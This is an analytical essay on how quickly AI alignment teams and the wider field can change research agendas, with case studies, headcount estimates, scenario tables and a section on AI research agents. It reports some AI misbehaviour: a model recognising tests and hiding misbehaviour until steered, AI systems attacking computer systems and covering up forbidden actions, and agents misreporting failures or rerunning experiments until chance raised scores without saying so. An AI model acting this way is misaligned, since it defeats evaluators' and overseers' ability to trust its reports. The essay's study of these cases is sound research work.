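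Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and it doesn't yet show that neurons are useful for safety. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether they are in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study of language models done as part of a fellowship at Anthropic. They could steer a model with individual neurons about as well as with trained methods. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

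In Wu's model, the best policy sometimes returns to approaches it abandoned earlier. Much of the field had abandoned the study of individual neurons, but at least one of the people who returned to it, Cammarata, already knew the evidence well from working on the original studies of the image model. If everyone with that experience had left interpretability, the return would probably have taken longer.

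### Anthropic's gradual change

Anthropic's interpretability team announced its change of agenda a year after Google DeepMind's and put more emphasis on growing demand for its help. According to Lindsey, the team had already shifted to a horizon of 18 months or less over the previous year, when it also did new research on how models think.

One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers who rely on reading a model's reasoning may therefore miss more problems. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Interpretability researchers are well placed to help investigators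 find out what a model was "thinking" when it did these things. The older goal had also proved difficult, while attempts to translate a model's internal activity into text were going better.

Part of the team had tried this kind of work on a small scale. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour on its existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's group of five measured how the model's internal activity differed between a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real conversation. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activity during the tests, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda, Smith and colleagues regard this as a good example of useful interpretability, and note that sparse autoencoders did no better. They also note that the subtraction might itself have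 caused some of the misbehaviour, though they think this is unlikely here.

The whole team announced its new priorities more than a year later. By then it had seen what a few members could do with the new approach, and this test had cost much less than moving everyone at once. The foundation could similarly start by paying five of its forty researchers to try agenda B. It would have to choose them carefully, since five enthusiasts might learn B much faster than the other thirty-five.

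Some of the older ideas survived the change, including learning by reconstruction, which sparse autoencoders use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that starts from two copies of a language model. One learns to describe the original model's internal activity in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic used the system to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

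Several of the system's designers, including Emmanuel Ameisen, Joshua Batson and Lindsey, had worked on Anthropic's earlier attempts to trace circuits. Anthropic's team changed its target but largely kept its people and its subject, so it mostly avoided having to build new working relationships, and many of its tools remained useful.

Both companies also recruited people who had already found weaknesses in the old methods, which can let a team change direction without first persuading every existing member. Kantamneni and Engels co-led the critical study at MIT. Kantamneni moved to Anthropic, and Engels joined Google DeepMind's team and helped write its December statement.

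### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute leaves technical research

MIRI took much longer to change agenda. In 2017 it began new lines of technical research, which it mostly kept private. In its year-end update for 2020, MIRI reported limited progress, and its research leaders began to look for more promising paths. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would put policy first, public communication second and research third.

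MIRI's leaders had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time unless governments stopped the race to build superhuman AI. During 2023 they had also seen politicians and the public become more willing to discuss the danger. They therefore had evidence about the prospects of other work as well as about their own research.

MIRI announced its new strategy three years after it reported limited progress. Google DeepMind's team published its statement on changing agenda nine months after its negative results, and had started new work well before the statement. MIRI's leaders had no neighbouring technical agenda that they believed in, so they had to look for an alternative before they could move.

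Some of MIRI's leaders could still use their expertise. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had spent many years thinking about how alignment could fail, and in 2025 they published a book about it for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Theorists who specialised in agent foundations had less to offer a policy campaign. MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team in 2024, and some of the team's members continued the research elsewhere. MIRI also built a new team to work on technical questions in AI governance.

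So MIRI changed agenda partly by replacing its staff. This can still be a good decision, but a funder that expected MIRI's theorists to become policy researchers would have been disappointed. The change also left agent foundations without one of its main employers. After 2024, someone else would have to fund the unpopular theoretical work that Krakovna had valued MIRI for doing.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team breaks up

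OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to align AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups.

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, he said he had disagreed with its leadership about the company's priorities for some time, and that his team, Superalignment, had sometimes struggled to get the computing power it needed. No negative research result prompted the team's break-up.

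Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May. He announced that his new team would work on scalable oversight, using weak models to supervise stronger ones, and automating alignment research, all of which his old team had also pursued. John Schulman, who had taken over OpenAI's alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024, saying he wanted to focus on alignment and return to hands-on research. Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence. Jeff Wu, who had worked on sparse autoencoders at OpenAI, has since helped design Anthropic's natural language autoencoders.

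Leike changed employer but kept his agenda, whereas Google DeepMind's team did the opposite. If Gathmann and Schönberg are right that skill depends on the work and not the employer, Leike should have kept most of his. But he lost access to OpenAI's code and internal models, as well as some of his colleagues and whatever remained of the promised computing power. An agenda can suffer badly when its team breaks up, even if every researcher stays committed to it.

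Publications from work already under way can hide the loss of a team for a while. In June 2024 OpenAI published research on sparse autoencoders in GPT-4 that listed Sutskever and Leike as authors, although both had already left. A funder that counted publications might not have noticed for months that the team was gone.

### Unrecorded failures

These accounts probably make changing agenda look easier than it is, because teams that try to move and then go back rarely publish anything about the attempt. People who lose their jobs in a change of strategy may also say little about it, so well-known researchers such as Leike are easier to trace than their junior colleagues.

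None of the four organisations has published a comparison of its researchers' output before and after the change. A fair comparison would be hard to make because the two interpretability teams changed their standard of success as well as their work, and AI models became much more capable over the same period. If DeepMind's researchers found more useful results in 2026 than in 2024, the reason may be that they had more interesting models to study.

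A funder could gather better evidence fairly cheaply by asking each group that changes agenda to record when each researcher began the new work and when they first completed a project without close supervision. Reviewers who already work on the new agenda could then rate these projects without knowing who did them. The records would also have to include researchers who left or returned to their old agenda, since otherwise they would cover only the successful moves.

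### Buying expertise from outside

An organisation that quickly needs skills its staff lack can look for people who already have them. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff struggled that summer to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, for more than $5 billion. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times.

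That is several times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the field in 2026, so few philanthropic funders could afford to acquire expertise this way. But the price would have included Goodfire's technology and commercial prospects, so hiring interpretability researchers costs much less.

Buying an established team avoids most of the ramp-up time, because its members already know the subject and one another. But if OpenAI had bought Goodfire, the purchase would not have added any interpretability researchers to the field. It might even have made Goodfire's researchers less available to other companies, including Anthropic, one of Goodfire's backers. OpenAI would also have had to persuade the researchers to stay.

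The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If Cammarata is right about neurons, a company that hires specialists in sparse autoencoders might be hiring for skills that are losing value. The company needs some expertise to judge that dispute before it hires, but the people most qualified to judge it often have a stake in the answer.

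OpenAI has since arranged to use Goodfire's skills without owning it. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced that Goodfire and three other outside groups, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication.

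The foundation could do this on a smaller scale by paying a group experienced in agenda B to work alongside some of its forty researchers for a few months. It would get useful work on B immediately, and could see which of its own people learned quickly before asking any of them to give up A.

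## How fast the alignment field could move if a main agenda failed

The field as a whole can't borrow experts to teach its researchers, as the foundation can for its forty, because every expert who moves to help one organisation leaves another. If an agenda that employed a large part of the field failed, the remaining agendas would have to absorb its researchers with the mentors and tools they already had. How long this took would depend first on what had failed.

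### Three grades of failure

In the mildest case, only a method fails. When sparse autoencoders worked less well than Google DeepMind's interpretability team had hoped, its researchers kept their subject and most of their tools, and could still study a model's internal activity with linear probes.

An agenda fails more seriously when its goal proves unachievable. If nobody can fully reverse-engineer a large network, an agenda with that goal will fail even if it finds better techniques for identifying circuits. Its researchers could still move to related work such as applied interpretability, but they would need a new way to decide which results matter.

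If several agendas share an assumption that proves false, they may all fail. In the 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, the entries *Inoculation prompting* and *Inference-time* list the same assumptions, including that a model would find it hard to deceive people without practice. The first entry covers a training method in which developers ask a model to misbehave mildly so that it does not learn to misbehave more widely. The second covers steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. If the assumption about deception is false, a researcher who moves from one of these agendas to the other is no better off. People working on these methods might not accept the list, though.

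Much of interpretability depends on future AI still running on something like today's networks and chips. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* describes a small agenda whose researchers worry that probes and steering would not transfer to other kinds of computing, such as brain-like hardware.

The false assumption behind an agenda could also be a pessimistic one. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) links 24 agendas to the problem that human values are fragile and hard to specify. If specifying them turned out to be easy, that would be good news, but many researchers on those agendas would need to work on something else.

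If an assumption shared by several agendas fails, the best agenda for researchers to move to is one that never relied on it, but it may be small and hard to enter. Agent foundations, for example, depends less than most agendas on how today's models work, and very few people could teach it to newcomers.

### How many researchers there are

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) lists 70 organisations and estimates that the field had about 620 full-time-equivalent (FTE) technical staff in September 2025. Its author looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an "intuitive guess". Readers soon found that one organisation was listed twice, and a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said the center had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed.

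The list also gives each organisation a single category, so all 40 Anthropic researchers on it count as interpretability and all 50 at UK AISI count as evaluations. The active organisations add up to about 120 FTE in interpretability, 100 in evaluations and 8 in agent foundations.

The list probably has too few people at AI companies, with 85 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Using Olson's figure instead of the 85 would raise the field's total to about 900. But Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* points out that Olson's column doesn't define "safety", and some of these people may do work that has little to do with alignment.

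Estimates for single agendas are rougher still. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety gives 100 to 200 FTE for full reverse engineering, about as many as the other list has for all of interpretability. It gives 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability and another 30 to 60 for *Other interpretability*, but the two entries name exactly the same people, so adding them would probably count some researchers twice. The review also estimates that more than 500 FTE "in some sense" work on improving models' behaviour through training, because it includes the teams at most AI companies that do this as part of making a product.

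The field growth analysis finds that technical FTE grew by 21% a year between 2010 and 2025. Recent growth looks faster, at 27% a year from its author's earlier estimate of about 300 technical FTE in 2022 to 620 in 2025, though a more complete list may explain part of the rise. At either rate, the 2025 count would reach roughly 800 FTE in December 2026. This is a reasonable working figure for people at dedicated safety organisations and teams, and a broader definition could easily double it.

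The mix of agendas in published safety papers can change greatly within five years. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), interpretability and related work fell from 55.9% of papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, while work on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18% to 60%. Some of the early years had fewer than 50 papers, so the shares for those years are unreliable. Many alignment researchers publish on internet forums instead of at conferences, which probably makes agent foundations look smaller than it is.

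### What newcomers could do alone

These shares can change a great deal without anyone switching agenda. Suppose agenda A has a share s of a field that grows at a rate g a year, nobody leaves A, and all newcomers join other agendas. After n years, A's share is s / (1 + g)ⁿ. In the table, A starts at 50%.

| Yearly growth | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 41% | 34% | 28% |
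| 25% | 40% | 32% | 26% |
| 27% | 39% | 31% | 24% |
| 36% | 37% | 27% | 20% |

The 36% row shows how many people the MATS training programme might add to the field in a year if it expanded as planned. According to MATS (2026), its summer 2026 round placed about 120 fellows, and it has begun to run three rounds a year. Three rounds of that size would train 360 people a year. MATS says 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. At that rate, 288 of the 360 would stay, or 36% of an 800-person field. This figure is probably too high for technical research, because MATS also trains people for policy work and some fellows would have joined the field anyway.

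Machine learning changed direction in much this way. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* counts papers at five leading conferences. The number with a language-model keyword rose from fewer than 340 in 2022 to 3,720 in 2025, while the total number of papers rose by about 11,000. Language-model research could therefore have grown this fast without any drop in the number of papers on older topics. Machine translation, a major topic at one of the conferences with 64 papers in its best year, stayed roughly flat there after 2022 while the number of language-model papers grew.

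A's falling share of the field can exaggerate how many researchers have left it. In an 800-person field with 400 people on A, 21% annual growth brings A's share down to 28% in three years if all newcomers work on other agendas, but the original 400 are still working on the failed one. Redirecting newcomers also helps only with those who would otherwise have joined A. That is perhaps half of the first year's 168 newcomers, or about 32 of them if A had 150 people instead of 400.

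Programme dates also limit how quickly newcomers can join. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, says that most programmes run once or twice a year and accept applications only briefly. For the autumn 2026 round, MATS (2026) closed applications on 7 June, began the fellowship on 28 September and planned to end it on 4 December. A funder who decided in mid-June to back agenda B would have missed that round.

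The most serious limit is the supply of people who can teach. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations lacked senior researchers to supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people well, so organisations turn away promising candidates even when they have money to hire them. MATS uses about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. A rush of newcomers into another agenda would need a large share of that agenda's experienced staff to supervise them.

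Funders could instead try to recruit people who need less supervision. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) proposes looking in IT consulting firms, and tests some of their machine-learning staff with a work trial of several days. These firms could supply engineers, but consultants are unlikely to know which alignment problems are worth working on. Senior people also find the field hard to enter. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described entering it as the most complicated career change they had made.

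### Where the time would go

Recognising failure may be the longest stage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, finds that researchers often accept methods because the results look plausible, without rigorous testing. It calls better evaluation and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing open problems. Without a rigorous test, supporters and critics can disagree for years. The shallow review lists eight critiques of reverse engineering, even though 100 to 200 people were still working on it. Google DeepMind's team spent 17 months on sparse autoencoders before publishing its decisive negative results.

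The field's close social ties may add to the delay. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers and funders who live and work close together in a few cities, where they can mistake groupthink for truth. Company secrecy makes this worse. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of publications affected which projects people would take on, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper they may not be allowed to publish. If this discourages people from testing a company's favoured method, the rest of the field will learn about its problems late.

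Publication data is a poor way for a funder to predict such a change. *Topical Phase Transitions* uses data up to 2021 to set four warning signs that a topic is about to surge. Of the topics that these signs picked out for 2023 to 2025, only 27% surged, compared with 13.5% of all topics. The signs also missed 37% of the surges. Spotting a topic that is about to fail would probably be harder, because papers already under way keep appearing after researchers lose confidence.

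Google DeepMind's team chose a new agenda within four months of accepting that its old one had failed, while MIRI took three years. Large organisations' internal rules can also cause delays. Some of MATS's interviewees could have taken on more staff but could not get approval for the posts.

Training programmes give some idea of how long retraining takes. A MATS fellowship lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and fellows can apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding, so the full course takes roughly 8 to 15 months. Employers told MATS that three-month projects are often too short to show who can work independently. An experienced researcher who changes agenda should learn to carry out projects faster than a new fellow, but may not learn to choose them any faster.

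There is less evidence about rebuilding tools and teams. MATS's interviewees said applicants often struggle to navigate a large, unfamiliar codebase, which would slow researchers who change employers. Moving into theory requires little software but may leave a researcher without any of their former colleagues.

First results can come quickly when experts supervise the work. Anthropic's fellows have four months to produce something publishable (Almeida, 2026, *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute*). In one project, fellows found that a model with a preference for owls can pass it to another model through lists of numbers, as long as both started from the same base model. Most people take longer. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, between 33% and 40% of those from the latest round had published anything since joining, compared with 64% to 83% from the previous two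 rounds. The groups were small, and successful alumni were probably more likely to answer.

These programmes also choose their fellows carefully. MATS made offers to about 120 of its 2,200 applicants, whereas nobody would have selected a failed agenda's researchers for the new work. The estimates below allow for this difference, but those for distant agendas are little better than guesses.

| Stage | Months, neighbouring agenda | Months, distant agenda | Likely bottleneck |
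|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising failure | 6–18 | 6–18 | Tests that an unsound approach would fail |
| Deciding where to go | 1–6 | 6–36 | An alternative that people believe in |
| Retraining | 2–6 | 12–36 | Experienced mentors |
| Rebuilding tools and teams | 1–6 | 3–12 | Senior engineers and access to models |
| First useful results, from the start of the new work | 4–12 | 18–48 | People who can choose projects |

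Retraining and rebuilding happen while researchers are working towards their first results, so the total leaves them out and adds the other three rows. The total is about one to three years for a neighbouring agenda and two and a half to eight and a half years for a distant one. Scientists moved into COVID-19 research much faster, but they did not first have to be persuaded that the problem was real. AI research agents might shorten several of these stages.

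### If 150 researchers had to move

Suppose full reverse engineering has 150 FTE, the middle of the shallow review's range, and its researchers accept that the goal is out of reach. The timeline starts then and excludes the months they took to recognise the failure. Thirty leave alignment. The other 120 spend three months deciding what to work on next, then 80 start on neighbouring agendas such as applied interpretability and evaluations, and 40 start on distant ones.

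The hardest thing to estimate is how productive researchers eventually become after switching agendas. MATS multiplies applicants' research-skills scores by 1 if their experience directly matches the work they want to do, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.60 if it is distant. The scenario uses these weights as the long-run productivity of researchers who switch, relative to specialists in the new agenda. The weights are hiring judgements that nobody has checked against later output, but they come from people whose job is to select alignment researchers.

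Output rises steadily from zero to that level over 6 months in a neighbouring agenda and 18 months in a distant one. Until then, each person also takes up a tenth of an established researcher's time. Over the first six months, the 80 people in neighbouring agendas average half their eventual output, which is as much as 34 specialists produce. The 40 in distant agendas average the output of 4 specialists, and supervising all 120 takes the time of 12 established researchers. On average, the receiving agendas therefore gain the equivalent of 26 researchers from a group of 150.

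The first row of the table shows this case, and each other row changes one assumption. The last column gives the total effort gained over two years. That total would be 300 researcher-years if all 150 researchers had been specialists on the right agendas from the start.

| Assumptions | Gain at 6 months | Gain at 12 months | Gain at 24 months | Researcher-years over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
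| As described | 26 | 76 | 92 | 116 |
| 60 people leave instead of 30 | 20 | 57 | 69 | 87 |
| Learning takes twice as long | 7 | 45 | 78 | 82 |
| Deciding takes nine months instead of three | 0 | 26 | 84 | 72 |
| All 120 have to join distant agendas | 0 | 24 | 72 | 54 |

Whether researchers can move to neighbouring agendas has the largest effect on how much effort the field recovers over the two years as a whole. If a shared assumption fails and rules out those agendas too, the field recovers less than half as much effort as it would if only the goal of reverse engineering had failed. A slow decision does almost as much harm in the first year, but the field has mostly caught up by the end of the second. People who leave the field are a permanent loss, and at the end of the two years, doubling their number does slightly more damage than ruling out every neighbouring agenda.

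The ranking depends on how much each assumption changes. If just 40 of the 80 people heading for neighbouring agendas had to join distant ones instead, the two-year total would be 85, about the same as if 60 people left.

The scenario may also assume too many mentors. Pragmatic interpretability, the most obvious destination, has perhaps 45 people. If a third of them can supervise and each takes three experienced researchers at a time, they can train 45 at once. Eighty arrivals would need two rounds, so some would wait months for proper supervision unless they joined other agendas. Good team leaders from the failed agenda could reduce the problem, since people who move together can often supervise one another's engineering while they learn to judge the new work.

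Newcomers would help fill the gap. At 21% growth, about 70 people would have joined the failed agenda over those two years, and they could all start on other agendas instead. They would outnumber the 30 who left, but they would be less experienced and would compete with the 120 for the same mentors.

### Shortening the delay

A funder could keep small teams working in minority agendas so that researchers who have to move into them have someone to learn from. Suppose such a team has six members, and each can teach three newcomers well enough to halve the time they need to become productive. If 18 people join a distant agenda, this teaching gains only about five researcher-years over two years, while keeping the team going for three years beforehand takes 18 researcher-years. As a training reserve, the team uses more researcher time than it saves, even if the main agenda is certain to fail.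 The reason to keep it has to be its own research, which few other people are doing and which is already under way when the main agenda fails. The funder should therefore choose minority teams mainly for the quality of their work.

Shared tools take fewer resources per user and are useful whether or not an agenda fails. MATS's interviewees wanted newcomers to practise on a shared computing cluster and a large codebase like those inside AI companies. If such tools cut the time to learn a neighbouring agenda from six months to four, they would save about seven researcher-years in the scenario. But engineers would have to maintain them for years, and maintenance alone could take up the time saved. Tools built around one method can also lose their value when that method fails.

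Fellowships for people changing agenda could keep some of them from leaving. Anthropic's programme pays fellows $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing, which comes to roughly $127,000 per person over four months. Offering all 120 people the same terms would cost about $15 million, under 2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Senior researchers might want higher pay. Mentors' time is the bigger constraint, because more funding cannot quickly increase it. Anthropic now also offers established technical leaders paid placements of six weeks to six months, which Larkin lists among the newest programmes. A similar programme for existing alignment researchers could admit people as soon as an agenda failed, without waiting for the next annual round.

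Better references would be an easier improvement. Employers told MATS that they rely heavily on people they trust who have worked directly with the applicant. A respected reverse-engineer may have no such contact in evaluations. Interviewees suggested that each fellow's mentor write a standard assessment of qualities such as judgement, speed and independence. Some also wanted four-week trials, which would let them try out four or five times as many people. Mentors would have to spend time on both, and a four-week trial leaves little room for research.

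Agreeing in advance on what would count as failure could save the most research time. In the scenario, starting the move six months earlier gains 44 researcher-years over two years, while a decisive test that took ten people six months to design and run would use only five. But a misleading test could lead all 150 people to abandon a sound agenda. They would then produce the equivalent of 116 researcher-years elsewhere over the same two years, instead of 300 where they were, a loss of 184 if the work is equally valuable and nobody goes back.

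With these figures, the field should move everyone at once only if it is more than about 81% sure that the agenda has failed. Otherwise it should wait six months for a clear answer. It could still take smaller steps as soon as a target is missed. The most useful step is to send newcomers to other agendas until a second test is complete, because they lose almost nothing if the first test was wrong.

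## Whether AI research agents remove the switching costs

The estimates of how fast the field could move assume that people do the research. AI agents, which can write code, run experiments and respond to the results, now do some of it for them. An optimist could therefore argue that switching costs are about to disappear:

1. Agents do a growing share of research work.
2. The same model can work on any agenda without retraining.
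3. Research capacity therefore becomes as mobile as computing time.

If this is right, the foundation could run agents on A this month and on B the next, and what its forty researchers know would matter much less. But the conclusion also depends on which work agents take over. If they mainly do engineering, they are replacing the part of research that was easiest to move, since researchers could already carry most of their engineering skill from one empirical agenda to another.

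### How much research agents do

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing model-serving code.

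OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company makes such estimates, though it revised the method before November. An AI classifier looked for evidence of each task's outcome and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and left out those with unclear outcomes. This omission matters here because judgement counts most in research with no clear outcome. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and the mix changed during the year, so some of the improvement may come from better delegation.

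Agents still need supervision on longer work. In the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal data with extrapolations from benchmarks. It implies that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes, whereas the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours. One objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look less reliable than they are.

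Agents are doing a fast-growing share of the work. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a broad prompt while people supervise. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. But at OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents produced in August.

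### Choosing projects and recognising findings

Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Its graders checked each piece of work by hand against a rubric of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

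*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders of the previous round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. One of its examples shows why such a score is hard to interpret. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on other models' output length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher experienced in evaluations would probably have noticed the mistake at once, but one who had arrived from agent foundations a month earlier might have published it.

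Agents do worse still when they have to run a whole project. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers to state their main research questions. They then gave agents these questions, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing and model use. The original researchers rejected both resulting papers. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first day. When automated reviews pointed out problems, the agents added caveats and carried on.

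Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that agents had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their own group are known for doubting that AI will soon automate AI research. But Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a similar weakness in a test with a numerical score. They gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen. Adjusted for slower training, the better result achieved 15% of the paper's gains, apparently by copying older methods. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a higher score, and neither write-up made this clear.

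These limits may not last. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026; not the Myers who studied the NIH) found that the newest models produced better study designs than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also mention broader analyses in which AI's taste in experiments has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

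### Is the same model equally useful on every agenda?

A model needs no retraining to start on another agenda, and its operators can reassign the chips it runs on within days, faster than any group of human specialists could change projects. In August, OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons. The following week, the affected kind of training used 59.2% less computing power on Astra, and increased use on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

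An agent that can start work on any agenda may not be equally productive on all of them. The best evidence from alignment comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each a single failure to reduce, such as deception or sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the benchmark scores to improve the method. The best methods greatly reduced all ten failures. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

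Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the best automated methods did better. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not help. If these results hold up, a funder could move a lot of effort into this part of alignment training without finding many people who already know it. But eight hours is a short time for a person to develop a training method, and the agents could test far more ideas.

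Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks for them already existed. They contrast these failures with scalable oversight, where people have to judge the work and may miss errors. An automated researcher is more dangerous there because a convincing wrong answer can pass as a success. Full reverse engineering has a similar problem, since researchers often accept explanations that merely look plausible.

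Theory lies somewhere between the two. AI can now prove results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and a computer can check formal proofs. This could remove much of the barrier that kept engineers out of agent foundations. But a proof checker can confirm only that a theorem follows from its definitions. Someone still has to decide whether those definitions describe the AI systems people are worried about, and researchers in agent foundations spend years learning to do this.

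Informal proofs also need careful reading. The Rundown AI describes a set of mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October, many with formal versions. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians could find that kind of mistake quickly because they agree on what counts as a proof, but researchers in a young alignment agenda may not agree on what counts as a result.

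Automated reviewers can help when they have code to run. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote and reviewed 936 studies, and were reliable checkers when they ran the code. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Automated review is harder to trust when there is no code to run. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that scores from one automated reviewer cannot be trusted on their own, and Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

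### Which research capital agents can replace

Agents come closer to supplying explicit knowledge than any of the other four kinds of specialised research capital. A researcher who moves to agenda B can ask a model to explain that agenda's literature, definitions and standard methods. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at the sessions where teams helped researchers with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Newcomers to an agenda could get much of the same help from agents without taking up its experts' time.

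Agents also write most of the small tools a newcomer needs and can navigate unfamiliar code. Large systems are harder for them, as OpenAI's 25% success rate on code for serving models suggests. A researcher who leaves a company still loses access to its private code and models, however good their agents are.

Tacit skill remains scarce, but agents could help people acquire it faster. If agents cut the time to test an idea from four months to one, a researcher's taste should improve much sooner. The gain would be much smaller on an agenda where the slow part is deciding whether a result means anything. Researchers who let agents interpret every experiment may also learn less from each one.

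Agents can take over some of a team's roles, so a researcher may no longer have to find an engineer on the new agenda before starting. That could make people with many collaborators more willing to move, since they would depend less on those collaborators. But agents do not supply the trust that lets a team stop an unpromising project on one member's hunch. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, which suggests that most of the team was still worth keeping.

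AI research agents may make reputation more valuable. When anyone can produce a competent-looking paper on agenda B, readers have to decide which papers deserve hours of checking. An author's record is a convenient guide, but an established researcher who moves to B has no record there.

Scientists' use of these tools fits this division. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to suggest directions, but usually supplied the specific research question themselves. They asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a task needed more scientific expertise. A researcher new to an agenda may not know when to ask for these.

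There is little evidence about people working outside their own field. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that use of Codex, originally a tool for programmers, was growing fastest among people who are not software developers. In June 2026 the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much output with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025. This shows that people will use agents for unfamiliar work, but these figures don't measure the quality of that work. A good test would give the same problem in agenda B to newcomers with agents, newcomers without them and B's specialists, and have other specialists grade the results without knowing who produced them.

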